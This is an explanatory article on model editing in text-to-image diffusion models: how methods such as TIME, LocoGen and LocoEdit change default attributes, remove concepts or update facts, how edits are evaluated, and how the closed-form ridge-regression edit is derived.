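# Editing what a text-to-image diffusion model assumes, and checking that the edit holds

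## What an image model assumes when the prompt does not say

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Examples are Stable Diffusion, FLUX, Qwen-Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 2. Prompts are short and pictures are full of detail, so the model has to supply most of what appears in the picture. People rarely give a colour when they ask for roses, or a sex when they ask for a chief executive. Models fill these gaps consistently enough that researchers can measure how they do it. Since 2023 researchers have also been able to change this behaviour quickly, by computing new values for a small share of the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves. This is a form of model editing.

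### From noise to picture

Most of this research concerns diffusion models. To make one, developers add varying amounts of random noise to a very large set of captioned images and train a neural network to predict the added noise from the noisy image, the noise level and the caption. To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise. At each step the network estimates the noise and the program removes some of it, until a clean image is left. Stable Diffusion 1.4, the model used in much of the early editing research, takes 50 steps by default. It works on a compressed version of the picture and expands it at the end. The random seed determines the starting noise, and different seeds give different pictures for the same prompt, so any claim about what a model usually draws needs to be based on many seeds.

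A second network, the text encoder, splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a list of numbers called a token embedding. The embedding depends on the neighbouring words, so "roses" gets a different embedding in "a pack of blue roses" than in "a pack of roses". Editing depends on that difference.

Details that the prompt leaves open take shape at different points in a run. In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) trained a language model to read the internal state of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium at steps 6, 13 and 21 of 28 and answer questions about the finished picture. Layout, lighting and viewpoint were largely readable at step 6, while accuracy on colours, textures and clothing rose considerably at later steps. A low early score could also mean, as they note, that the language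 model missed information that was already there, so the evidence is weaker for details that seem to settle late.

### Inside one cross-attention layer

In Stable Diffusion 1.x, text and image meet in the cross-attention layers, of which version 1.4 has 16. Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov (2023), in *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, set out the arithmetic. Write cᵢ for the embedding of the i-th token. The layer contains two weight matrices, the key matrix W_K and the value matrix W_V, and multiplies every embedding by both:

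kᵢ = W_K cᵢ  and  vᵢ = W_V cᵢ

The half-finished image supplies the other ingredient. For each small region of the picture the layer computes a query, a vector that summarises the visual features there. It takes the dot product of the query with every key, divides by the square root of the key's length m, and passes the scores through the softmax function, which turns them into positive weights that add up to one. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the attention map M and the output O are:

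M = softmax(QKᵀ / √m)  and  O = MV

Suppose the prompt is "a vase of roses" and a petal is forming in the region. The weights might be 0.8 on "roses", 0.15 on "vase" and 0.05 on the rest. The region then receives the sum of the words' value vectors, each multiplied by its weight, and later layers build on this mixture. A word's value vector is therefore what a region receives from it, and the word's key controls how much.

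Keys and values come from the text alone. They are the same at the first step and the fiftieth, whatever the seed, so a change to W_K or W_V alters what a word contributes to every picture the model will make. (FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 process text and image together and have no separate layers of this kind.)

### Implicit assumptions

An implicit assumption is a visual attribute that the model supplies when the prompt does not specify it. The word "assumption" describes a pattern in the output and does not imply that the model holds beliefs. For "a pack of roses", Stable Diffusion 1.4 produces red ones. Orgad and colleagues report that only 4% of its images for "A photo of a CEO" contained female figures. This is best read as a figure for CEO prompts in general, because their results table computes it over a group of other prompts, such as "A CEO laughing". The wording can matter a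 lot. The same model produced female figures in 76% of images for "A painting of a designer" and in 16% for "a designer laughing".

*Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) calls these assumptions attribute hallucination. Its examples are a doctor who comes out male in a white coat and a wedding cake that is always tall, tiered and white. The paper's definition covers any attribute that the prompt does not imply, which is too broad for editing, because a painted rose has to have some colour. An editor needs to know how lopsided the model's choices are across many pictures.

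Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues (2024), in *GRADE*, measure exactly this. They generate 600 images from six prompts that mention, say, a cookie but not its shape, have a vision model name the shape in each image, and compute the entropy of the resulting distribution. If p(v) is the share of images with shape v, and there are n possible shapes, the score is:

H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v) / log₂ n

A score of 0 means every cookie has the same shape, and 1 means all the shapes are equally common. In one case, 98% of the generated cookies were round. Stable Diffusion 1.4 averaged 0.64 over 405 pairings of a concept with an attribute, while the newer Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1-dev both averaged 0.47. A low score shows that a model's defaults are narrow, but it doesn't show whether they are wrong, since most real cookies are round too.

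The defaults come largely from the training images. In *DIMCIM*, Teotia, Ross and colleagues (2025) compared the balance of attributes in one model's training images with the balance in its output and found a correlation of 0.85. There were exceptions, such as birds in flight, which were fairly common in the training images even though a prompt that just mentioned a bird produced a perched one. Rassin and colleagues put much of the blame for the defaults on captions. If the caption for a picture of a round cookie says only "cookie", the model learns to associate roundness with the word alone.

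Newer models still make these assumptions. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts for 1,831 scenes that leave open an attribute on which a known stereotype exists. Qwen-Image showed the stereotype in 52% of the images and its opposite in 5%. The paper selected these scenes from 4,705 because Qwen-Image leaned towards the stereotype in them, so 52% is not a rate for prompts in general. But Stable Diffusion 3, GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana 2 also leaned towards the stereotype on the same scenes.

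### Why an edit is possible

Stable Diffusion 1.4 produces blue roses when the prompt is "a pack of blue roses". The text encoder includes the color in its embedding of "roses", and the model's existing matrices turn that embedding into keys and values that lead to blue petals. To make roses blue by default, an editor supplies a source prompt ("a pack of roses") and a destination prompt ("a pack of blue roses"), then computes new key and value matrices. These stay close to the old weights but map the plain embedding of "roses" to nearly the same keys and values that the old matrices produced for the blue version. After the edit, the shorter prompt is enough to produce blue roses, which the model could already make.

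An edit can therefore only work as well as the model handles the destination prompt, which states the wanted attribute. Orgad and colleagues collected 147 pairs of source and destination prompts but excluded 43 because the unedited model failed too often on the destination prompt. Editing success correlated at 0.73 with the model's success on the destination prompt.

This premise is weakest in some of the cases where people most want an edit. In scenes where all three of Qwen-Image's sample pictures showed the stereotype, Dai and colleagues found that explicit requests for the stereotype succeeded 97% of the time, while explicit requests for its opposite succeeded only 54% of the time. The stereotype still appeared in 31% of the images for the opposite requests. When asked for "a woman mover helping with relocation", the model drew a man in every image they sampled. The premise is also weak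 for negation. When Teotia and colleagues asked several models for beds without pillows, the models drew pillows. An editor should therefore run the destination prompt first and check the output.

*Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (2026) traces the model's choices about unspecified details to the self-attention layers, in which parts of the image draw on one another, and finds them distinct from the components that handle explicit text. If that is right, an edit to the key and value matrices would act upstream of the choice, not on the layers that make it. The edit would make the bare word act as if the user had specified the detail, leaving less for the model to choose.

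### Other ways to get a blue rose

An edit to the model applies to every picture it makes afterward, even if the user doesn't know about the edit or ask for it. If someone instead recolors the roses in one finished picture from red to blue, the model will still produce red roses at the next request.

One can also leave the model unchanged and rewrite the user's prompt before it reaches the model, adding "blue" wherever roses are mentioned. This takes little effort and is easy to undo, but something has to recognise which assumption each prompt will trigger. Dai and colleagues had a language model rewrite prompts to make the images less stereotypical, and gave the results a combined score for low bias and fidelity to the prompt. Without further information, the rewriter lowered the score slightly, from 27.4 to 26.6 out of 100. When they told it which stereotype to avoid, the score rose to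 36.0. Orgad and colleagues object that a rule that inserts "male" or "female" at random will go wrong on "a pregnant doctor", whereas their edited model produced only women for that prompt. The objection is fair against a crude rule, but a language model that reads the prompt before rewriting it could avoid the mistake.

Fine-tuning, the third alternative, means training the model further towards the wanted result. It is slower and can damage unrelated abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. When Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned the text encoder towards the same targets as their edit, it took ten minutes instead of a fraction of a second, and many of the pictures came out incoherent. But they tried only this form of fine-tuning, with little to keep the model's output for other prompts from changing, so the result does not establish how well fine-tuning works in general.

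### Efficacy, generality and specificity

One edit in Orgad and colleagues' test set changes "A dog" to "A green dog". Three scores measure how well such an edit works.

Efficacy is how often the edited model gives the wanted result on the source prompt, here a green dog for "A dog". Generality is how often it does so on related prompts that were not used in the edit. For example, "A puppy" should now give a green puppy, and "A chihuahua" a green chihuahua. Specificity is how often prompts that the edit should not affect keep their old result. "A cat", "A fox" and "A wolf" should still give animals of an ordinary colour. The scores are based on 24 images per prompt. CLIP, a network that rates how well a picture matches a text, classified each image by which of two texts it matched better, for example "A cat" or "A green cat".

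| | Unedited model | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 10.5% | 88.1% |
| Generality | 12.3% | 69.0% |
| Specificity | 90.1% | 68.3% |

These are averages over the 104 pairs that passed the filter, each edited separately. The unedited model scores only 90% on specificity, so some failures come from CLIP or from odd pictures, and 100% is not a realistic ceiling.

The last two scores, generality and specificity, trade off against each other. An edit that turned every animal green would have perfect generality and no specificity, and one that responded only to the exact words "A dog" would have the reverse. People have to decide which prompts the edit should affect, and in this case someone decided that a wolf does not count as a dog.

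### Where the method came from

The idea is older than diffusion models' popularity. Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, worked with a generative adversarial network, an earlier type of image generator that makes a picture in a single pass. They treated one layer of it as an associative memory, a matrix W that returns a stored value v when multiplied by the matching key k. To overwrite one entry with a new pair k′ and v′, they looked for the matrix that satisfies v′ = W₁k′ exactly while disturbing the other stored pairs as little as possible. The solution has a simple form:

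W₁ = W₀ + Λ(C⁻¹k′)ᵀ

Here C summarises the keys already in the memory, and Λ is a vector whose size makes the new pair hold. Real layers are not purely linear, so in practice the method kept the direction C⁻¹k′ and found Λ by a short optimisation. A user could copy a rider's hat onto a horse's head in one picture and mark a few more horses' heads as context. This gave the model a new rule in about eight seconds, and the horses it then generated wore hats. Another edit made trees grow out of church towers.

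Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) applied the same algebra to language models in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Their method, ROME, could make GPT-2 XL place Seattle's Space Needle in Paris. Across 7,500 false facts, ROME made the new statement more probable than the old one in 100% of cases and in 96% of rephrasings. Neighbouring facts held in 75% of cases, compared with 78% before any edit. Plain fine-tuning also reached 100% on the edited facts, but only 40% of neighbouring facts held.

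ROME edits one fact at a time. Meng, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands of facts with a method called MEMIT. After 10,000 edits to a single model, MEMIT's efficacy was 97%, compared with 21% for ROME applied repeatedly. The dog example follows their evaluation method. If an edit makes Michael Jordan a baseball player, the model should give the new answer to a reworded question about his sport, and should still answer "basketball" when asked about Kobe Bryant's.

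Orgad and colleagues introduced TIME in 2023 and, to their knowledge, it was the first method to edit text-to-image models in this way. It is simpler than its predecessors ROME and MEMIT in that it takes its target directly from the destination prompt, whereas they have to search for the vector that will produce the new fact. TIME then uses a closed formula to compute the new matrices in about 0.4 seconds on a consumer graphics card. These matrices make up 2.2% of the diffusion model's parameters.

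Technion's *Correcting Biases and Updating Knowledge in Image Generation Models*, a lay account from the university where TIME originated, describes the intended uses of three related editing methods. TIME corrects biases, such as the assumption that a developer is a man. UCE removes content, such as offensive material or the styles of particular artists. ReFACT updates facts. Its example, now out of date, is a model that generates Donald Trump for "President of the United States" and needs an edit to show Joe Biden.

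## Choosing which part of the model to change

TIME changes the key and value matrices in all 16 cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion 1.4. An editor could instead change only two of those layers, or only the text encoder. A smaller edit should disturb other prompts less, as long as it includes the weights that matter. Researchers have therefore tried to find where a model stores an association, such as the one between "Van Gogh" and swirling brushstrokes. They have mostly used two kinds of experiment, and the results seem at first to contradict each other.

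### Causal tracing

Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, adapted causal tracing, a technique that the developers of ROME had used on language models. It takes three runs of the model on one caption, say "a house in the style of Van Gogh":

1. In the clean run the model generates the picture as usual, and the program records the activations, which are the numbers each layer puts out.
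2. In the corrupted run the program adds random noise to the embedding of the subject, here "Van Gogh". The house comes out without the style.
3. In the restored run the program repeats the corrupted run, but at every denoising step it overwrites one layer's activations with those from the clean run.

If the style comes back, the layer counts as causal. The measure is CLIP-Score, CLIP's rating of a picture x against the caption c. For a layer a:

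effect(a) = | CLIPScore(x_restored(a), c) − CLIPScore(x_corrupted, c) |

The corrupted picture is the same whichever layer the program restores, so the first term is enough to rank the layers. People judged restored pictures for ten captions per attribute, and the lowest average score among the layers they accepted became the cut-off. The full test used 168 captions about objects, 560 each about style and colour, and 56 about actions. It excluded viewpoint and counting because the unedited model got them wrong too often.

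The experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.4, although the group's later paper gives the version as 1.5. The model's image network is a U-Net, which shrinks the picture in a series of "down" blocks, processes it at its smallest size in a middle block, and enlarges it again in "up" blocks. The network has cross-attention layers, self-attention layers, and ResNet blocks, which process visual features and take no input from the prompt's tokens.

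In the U-Net, restoring any one of many separate layers could bring back a given attribute. More of these layers were in the up blocks than elsewhere, and the set differed between attributes. Restoring the first self-attention layer brought back style but not objects, colour or action, while restoring a ResNet block in the down part brought back objects. Restoring cross-attention layers mostly brought back nothing, except that the one in the middle block brought back actions.

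The text encoder gave a much simpler result. It has 12 blocks, each with a self-attention layer and a small feed-forward network, but only the first self-attention layer mattered, and only at the last token of the subject ("Gogh"). This held for all four attributes, and again for the larger encoder in Stable Diffusion 2.1. Tokens in this kind of encoder can't draw on later ones, so "Gogh" is the first token where the whole name is available.

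Basu and colleagues then edited that layer with a closed-form method called Diff-QuickFix. Editing the first self-attention layer removed the unwanted styles and objects. The same edit to any of the other 11 self-attention layers left the pictures mostly unchanged, so in this case tracing did identify a good place to edit.

### LocoGen

The result did not hold for later models. In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, an overlapping team, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), repeated the tracing on SD-XL, a larger Stable Diffusion model, and on DeepFloyd, another open model. Neither model had a single causal place in its text encoder. About 5% of the layers in SD-XL's U-Net were causal, and DeepFloyd's U-Net had no strongly causal layers. The team observed that the single place appears only when a model uses one CLIP text encoder by itself. SD-XL combines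 two, and DeepFloyd uses T5, an encoder from a language model.

Their replacement, LocoGen, corrupts nothing. Normally all cross-attention layers receive the same token embeddings. LocoGen gives a few of them the embeddings of a different prompt and checks whether the picture changes. Suppose the model has M cross-attention layers:

1. Write N pairs of prompts. The first of each pair, Tᵢ, contains the attribute ("a house in the style of Van Gogh"), and the second, Tᵢ′, leaves it out or replaces it ("a painting").
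2. Pick a window size m. For each starting layer j, generate an image for every pair, with Tᵢ′ going to layers j to j + m − 1 and Tᵢ going to all the others.
3. Compute the average CLIP-Score of these images against Tᵢ. For a style or an object, choose the window with the lowest average, since there the attribute has disappeared most completely. For a fact, such as who the president is, score the images against the updated prompt Tᵢ′ and choose the highest.
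4. Use the smallest m for which some window passes a set threshold.

LocoGen's windows contain only neighbouring layers because testing every combination would take too much computation. SD-XL has 70 cross-attention layers, which allow about 12 million different sets of five but only 66 runs of five neighbours. With this restriction, LocoGen cannot discover two distant layers that act together.

These are the layers at which the chosen windows begin:

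| Model | Cross-attention layers | Style | Objects | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 16 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| OpenJourney | 16 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| SD-XL | 70 | 45 | 15 | 45 |

The windows are two layers long in version 1.5 and three to five in SD-XL. The numbering appears to start at one. If so, layer 6 of version 1.5 is the last cross-attention layer in the down blocks, layer 7 is the one in the middle block, and layers 8 and 9 are the first two in the up blocks. In software that counts from zero, these are layers 5 to 8, and using the original numbers would make a two-layer edit miss one of its intended layers.

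OpenJourney is a version of Stable Diffusion further trained on pictures from Midjourney, another image generator. Its locations match those of version 1.5, which suggests that they depend more on the architecture than on the later training. In DeepFloyd, the locations varied between prompts. The window began at layer 12 for the president of the United States, layer 6 for the British monarch, layer 12 for Van Gogh's style and layer 16 for Monet's. Anyone editing DeepFloyd would therefore have to search again for each prompt.

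Basu and colleagues report a study in which five people compared 132 pairs of pictures, each pair showing the model's normal output beside its output with the located layers altered. The raters saw a change in the attribute in 92.6% of their judgements, but this counts every rating above 1 on a scale from 1 to 5, including slight changes. They gave one of the top two ratings in 87% of judgements on facts, 62% on objects and 38% on style. They saw no pictures with other layers altered, so their ratings confirm only that the located layers have an effect. The evidence that these layers have more effect than their neighbours comes from the CLIP-Scores.

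### Why the two experiments disagree

In the tracing experiment, restoring a cross-attention layer almost never brought an attribute back. Yet LocoGen can remove a style by changing the input to two cross-attention layers, and TIME edits models successfully by changing only cross-attention layers.

Part of the explanation is that tracing tests whether restoring one layer can repair a broken run, whereas LocoGen tests whether changing a few layers can break a working one. Suppose Van Gogh's style needs the right text at both layer 8 and layer 9. Restoring either layer alone fails because the other still gets noise, so both would appear unimportant in tracing. When LocoGen changes the two together, the style disappears, so both count as controlling layers.

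The rest of the explanation is that a restored layer's activations come from the clean run at every step, and after the first few steps the clean run's half-finished picture already has some of Van Gogh's style. Any layer that processes the picture will carry that information, whether or not that layer helped produce the style. The first self-attention layer must be an example, because it comes before all the cross-attention layers within each step, so no text has yet reached the picture in that step. If restoring it brings back the style, the style must have come from the picture that earlier steps produced.

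A further test by Basu and colleagues in 2023 fits this reading. They restored one ResNet block and replaced the entire caption with noise at every cross-attention layer after it, and the model still generated the right object. By that point in the network, the image features were enough to specify the object without the text.

Tracing in the U-Net shows where information about an attribute is present while the picture forms, whereas LocoGen shows where the text has to enter for the attribute to appear. Neither experiment shows which weights hold the ability to produce swirling brushstrokes, which is what people usually mean when they ask where a model stores its knowledge of Van Gogh.

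Changing an implicit assumption depends on finding the part of the model that controls the output, because the model can already draw the wanted result. LocoGen comes close to testing such an edit in advance. It gives a layer the destination prompt, and the layer computes the same keys and values that the edited layer should produce from the source prompt. But LocoGen doesn't change the weights, so it can't show how the real edit will affect other prompts.

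The difference matters more for erasure, because an edit that controls the output can leave the model able to generate the concept. Basu and colleagues (2023) warn that a carefully optimised prompt might still produce the erased concept, since Diff-QuickFix removes nothing from the U-Net.

### The same gap in language models

Researchers working on language models had found this problem a little earlier. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, traced each one, and used ROME to overwrite it at various layers. If facts are easiest to change where tracing locates them, a strong tracing effect at a layer should go with a successful edit there. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero.

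They also measured how much of the variation in success each factor explained. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7%, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. ROME scored above 96% at every layer they tried except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain, and much of the 94.7% probably reflects the failure at that last layer. But tracing also added little with other editing methods, including fine-tuning, and on other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those comparisons the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

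Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what the model has built up at other layers. If so, tracing would correctly locate the information but not help in choosing where to edit.

It is also unsafe to infer from a successful edit that the edited part is where the model represents the concept. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied a language model with 1,024 attention heads, the small units that make up its attention layers. A standard method had picked out 16 of them as where the model represents truthfulness. When the edit simply added a fixed direction to each head's output, those 16 did far better than random heads. But when the researchers trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads, random sets often did just as well. They also edited 24 random heads one at a time, and five of them each matched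 the result of fine-tuning across the whole model.

This may explain why location mattered so much for Diff-QuickFix and so little for ROME. ROME searches for a suitable vector and can find one at many layers, whereas Diff-QuickFix copies its target from the replacement caption. Diff-QuickFix also adjusts only the subject's last token, and in later layers the other tokens have had more chances to pick up the subject's meaning. If this is right, location matters most for editors that use simple formulas, as most editors of image models do. Neither paper tested this on image models.

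### Do edits work better at the located layers?

LocoEdit applies a closed-form edit to the key and value matrices of only the layers that LocoGen locates. Basu and colleagues used it to remove artists' styles, turn trademarked characters into generic ones (R2-D2 into an ordinary robot) and update heads of state. It worked on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, OpenJourney and SD-XL, but it weakened styles less in 2.1 and SD-XL than in the other two. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, it was about as good as Diff-QuickFix for styles, better for facts and slightly worse for objects.

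The edits did little harm to images generated from ordinary prompts. Across 320 such prompts, the unedited model's average CLIP-Score was 30.04. After a style edit, the average was 29.99 with LocoEdit and 29.61 with Diff-QuickFix. After an object edit, it was 29.40 with LocoEdit and 29.32 with Diff-QuickFix.

On DeepFloyd the edits failed and the model produced incoherent images, even though LocoGen had found layers that controlled the output. The team attributes this to the T5 encoder. In T5 every token can draw on every other, so the meaning of "Van Gogh" spreads over the whole prompt, but LocoEdit changes the mapping only for the subject's last token. An edit therefore needs both a layer that controls the output and a formula that covers every token carrying the concept.

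None of this shows that editing selected layers is better than editing all of them. The 2024 paper claims it is, based on a few side-by-side pictures in which the model edited in all layers got some objects and facts wrong.

*Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (Kumar, Joly and colleagues, 2026) compares LocoEdit with UCE, a closed-form method that is not limited to located layers, on four recent models. A vision model checked whether the concept was missing from pictures whose prompts asked for it. It failed to recognise many styles even in pictures from unedited models, so the table includes the rate at which it would have called a concept "removed" without any edit, calculated from its accuracy on those pictures.

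| Model | Style: no edit | Style: LocoEdit | Style: UCE | Object: no edit | Object: LocoEdit | Object: UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 38% | 41% | 62% | 6% | 38% | 84% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 68% | 66% | 67% | 5% | 36% | 87% |
| Infinity-2B | 61% | 81% | 69% | 4% | 86% | 72% |
| Infinity-8B | 37% | 80% | 77% | 4% | 89% | 75% |

On Stable Diffusion 3.5, LocoEdit barely affected styles, and on FLUX neither method had any visible effect on them. For objects, UCE removed more than twice as much as LocoEdit on both models. LocoEdit preserved other content a little better, as expected from an edit that does less. When it removed one object from FLUX, the vision model still recognised 91% of the others, against 82% with UCE.

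The two Infinity models build a picture piece by piece instead of removing noise, but like the older Stable Diffusion models they have separate cross-attention layers that all receive the same text embeddings. On these models the order reverses, with LocoEdit removing more than UCE and in some respects doing more damage. After style removal on Infinity-2B, the vision model recognised the objects in 62% of pictures with LocoEdit and 74% with UCE.

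These results don't support the original reason for choosing layers, which was to get the same effect with less disturbance, because in most of the comparisons the method that removed more also damaged more. The results also don't isolate the effect of layer choice. The two methods use different formulas, and Kumar and colleagues had to change the search step for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX because text embeddings in those models change from layer to layer. A cleaner test would apply one formula to the located layers, to the same number of other layers, and to all layers.

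The evidence for localisation is more favourable in fine-tuning. *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (Zarei, Basu and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in these newer models, training only the located blocks preserved unrelated content better than training every block.

For pictures that a model has memorised from its training data, however, the evidence is against targeting specific weights. *Finding DoRI* (2025) reports that methods for finding and removing the responsible weights identify different ones, even for the same image. Fine-tuning that made no assumption about location suppressed the images more robustly. This may not apply to implicit assumptions, because copying one training picture exactly differs from a general habit such as drawing roses red.

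### The case for each site

For a Stable Diffusion 1.x model, editing all the cross-attention layers is still the natural starting point. It requires no search for which layers to edit, and TIME tested its efficacy, generality and specificity on implicit assumptions.

Editing only the few layers found by a search makes more sense in a larger model. In the comparison by Kumar and colleagues, LocoEdit needed 3 GB of extra memory on Stable Diffusion 3.5, and UCE needed 8 GB. The search took 100 to 400 seconds per model, and each edit after that took half a second or less with either method. The published layer numbers are only a rough guide for editing implicit assumptions, because they come from styles, well-known characters, cats and heads of state that were named in the prompt. Someone who wants to change the default colour of roses would have to run the search on rose prompts.

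The smallest part to change is a single matrix in one layer of the text encoder. In Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1, the same layer worked for every attribute tested. Tracing found no such layer in SD-XL or DeepFloyd, so the text encoder is a poor choice for those models. The edit also depends on the words in the prompt. After Basu and colleagues removed Van Gogh's style, the prompt "Starry Night painting", which shares no words with his name, still produced it. Because the encoder is a separate component, anyone who has the model's files can put the original back.

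The case for a closed-form edit is weakest in the self-attention layers and ResNet blocks, even though tracing located so much there. They take the picture as input, so there is no direct way to make them process one phrase as another. Basu and colleagues add that the U-Net layers identified by tracing contain non-linear steps, which rule out a simple formula. This is a particular problem for editing implicit assumptions, because evidence suggests that unspecified details are determined in self-attention.

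Before changing any weights, an editor can test different groups of cross-attention layers with little compute, giving the destination prompt to one group at a time and the source prompt to the remaining layers, over many seeds. If a small group produces the wanted result nearly as often as all the layers together, it is worth editing that group and comparing it with an edit of all the layers on prompts whose images should not change. If no small group does, editing all the layers is the better choice.

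## Computing the edit

TIME computes new key and value matrices from two short prompts and the model's existing weights. For the roses, the procedure is as follows:

1. Write the source prompt ("a pack of roses") and a destination prompt that repeats all its words ("a pack of blue roses").
2. Run both prompts through the text encoder, which produces one embedding per token.
3. Pair each source embedding cᵢ with the embedding of the same token in the destination prompt, written cᵢ*. "Roses" pairs with "roses". "Blue" has no partner, so discard it.
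4. In each cross-attention layer, multiply the destination embeddings by the old matrices. This gives the target keys kᵢ* = W_K cᵢ* and the target values vᵢ* = W_V cᵢ*.
5. In each layer, solve for new matrices that turn the source embeddings into nearly those targets while staying close to the old weights.

Each layer's solution is independent of the others, so a program can solve all 16 layers of Stable Diffusion 1.4 at once. The edit replaces two matrices in each layer, 32 in total. These matrices contain about 19 million weights, or 2.2% of the diffusion model, and TIME changes them in about 0.4 seconds.

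### Why "blue" can be discarded

Step 3 preserves the edit because "roses" comes after "blue" in the destination prompt, so its embedding already contains the colour. "A", "pack" and "of" come before "blue", so their embeddings are the same in both prompts. Their targets therefore equal their present keys and values, which helps keep the matrices close to their original values.

The padding at the end of the prompt carries the colour too. The encoder extends every prompt to 77 tokens by repeating an end marker. If each word of "a pack of roses" is one token, the start marker and four words leave 72 positions for end markers, all after "roses". Many language systems mask padding so that it stays meaningless, but CLIP's text encoder does not, as *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) explains.

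*STEDiff* (2026) reports that one of these end markers is enough to generate a similar picture. In *Padding Tone* (2025), Stable Diffusion 2 reached a CLIP-Score of 0.31 from the end marker alone, compared with 0.33 from the full prompt. An edit that changed only "roses" would leave 72 positions describing ordinary roses. TIME therefore edits the padding as well, as Arad, Orgad and Belinkov (2023) note in *ReFACT*.

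### The loss and its solution

Write W for the old value matrix of one layer and W′ for the new one. TIME looks for the W′ that makes this loss as small as possible:

L(W′) = Σᵢ ‖W′cᵢ − vᵢ*‖² + λ‖W′ − W‖²

The first term measures how far the new matrix's outputs for the source prompt are from their targets. The second is the sum of the squared changes to all the weights. The editor picks λ, a positive number that sets how strongly the loss penalizes changes to the weights. The loss for the key matrix is the same, with kᵢ* in place of vᵢ*.

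At the minimum the derivative with respect to W′ is zero. After division by two, that condition reads:

Σᵢ (W′cᵢ − vᵢ*)cᵢᵀ + λ(W′ − W) = 0

Here cᵢᵀ is the embedding written as a row, so a product such as vᵢ*cᵢᵀ is a matrix of the same shape as W. Collecting the terms that contain W′ on one side gives:

W′(λI + Σᵢ cᵢcᵢᵀ) = λW + Σᵢ vᵢ*cᵢᵀ

I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying both sides by the inverse of the bracket on the left gives the new matrix:

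W′ = (λW + Σᵢ vᵢ*cᵢᵀ)(λI + Σᵢ cᵢcᵢᵀ)⁻¹

The last step needs the inverse to exist. A square matrix has an inverse if it sends no vector except zero to zero. Take any non-zero vector x and multiply the bracket by it from both sides:

xᵀ(λI + Σᵢ cᵢcᵢᵀ)x = λ‖x‖² + Σᵢ (cᵢᵀx)²

The sum of squares cannot be negative, and λ‖x‖² is positive, so the total is always above zero and the inverse exists. Without λ, the total would be zero for any direction at right angles to every source embedding. Such directions exist because an embedding in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 768 entries and a prompt has only 77 tokens.

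This is a form of ridge regression. In the usual form, as presented in *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models* (2026), the second term is λ‖W‖², which makes the loss strictly convex, so it has a single minimum. TIME instead penalizes distance from the old weights, so a very large λ returns the old model rather than shrinking the weights to zero.

*Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) still uses this approach, starting from a weighted version of the same least-squares problem and applying it only to the value matrices.

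### A toy edit

Suppose embeddings have only two entries and the layer outputs a single number, the "blueness" of the roses. The source embedding is c = (1, 0). The old weights are W = (0, 0), so the blueness starts at 0. We set the target to 1 by hand to keep the example small.

The bracket λI + ccᵀ is a matrix with 1 + λ and λ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its inverse has 1/(1 + λ) and 1/λ on the diagonal. The other factor, λW + v*cᵀ, is (1, 0). The new weights are therefore:

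W′ = (1/(1 + λ), 0)

The blueness of the source prompt rises from 0 to 1/1.1 = 0.91 with λ = 0.1, but only to 0.50 with λ = 1. The second weight stays at 0 because the source embedding has no component in that direction.

With λ = 1, the edit stops halfway because that minimizes the loss. Leaving the weight unchanged gives a loss of 1 from missing the target, and hitting the target exactly gives a loss of 1 from changing the weight. Going halfway gives a loss of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5.

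### Choosing λ

In the toy edit λ = 1 halves the effect, but in Stable Diffusion it makes almost no difference. Orgad and colleagues tried a range of values on eight edits that they had set aside for tuning:

| λ | Generality | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 65.1% | 62.3% |
| 0.1 | 67.8% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 65.9% | 65.1% |
| 1,000 | 57.0% | 68.0% |
| 10,000 | 49.3% | 66.5% |
| 100,000 | 33.1% | 74.5% |

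The difference comes from the size of the embeddings. For a single source embedding, the formula closes a fraction ‖c‖²/(‖c‖² + λ) of the gap between the old output and the target. The toy embedding has a squared length of 1. A real embedding has 768 entries, and the formula sums over many embeddings, so λ has to reach the hundreds or thousands before it weakens the edit much.

Orgad and colleagues chose λ = 0.1 because it gave the highest harmonic mean of generality and specificity, an average that is low if either score is low. Someone who cares more about one score could reasonably choose a different value. In the table, though, raising λ improves specificity only slightly until most of the generality is lost.

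A λ that works for one model can fail on another. He, Zhang and Zhao (2024), in *Implicit Priors Editing in Stable Diffusion via Targeted Token Adjustment*, applied TIME to SD-XL with the default λ of 0.1, and the editing failed completely. They searched between 0.01 and 3,000 and found that 50 worked best. A smaller λ means a stronger edit, so the default probably failed because the edit was strong enough to damage the model.

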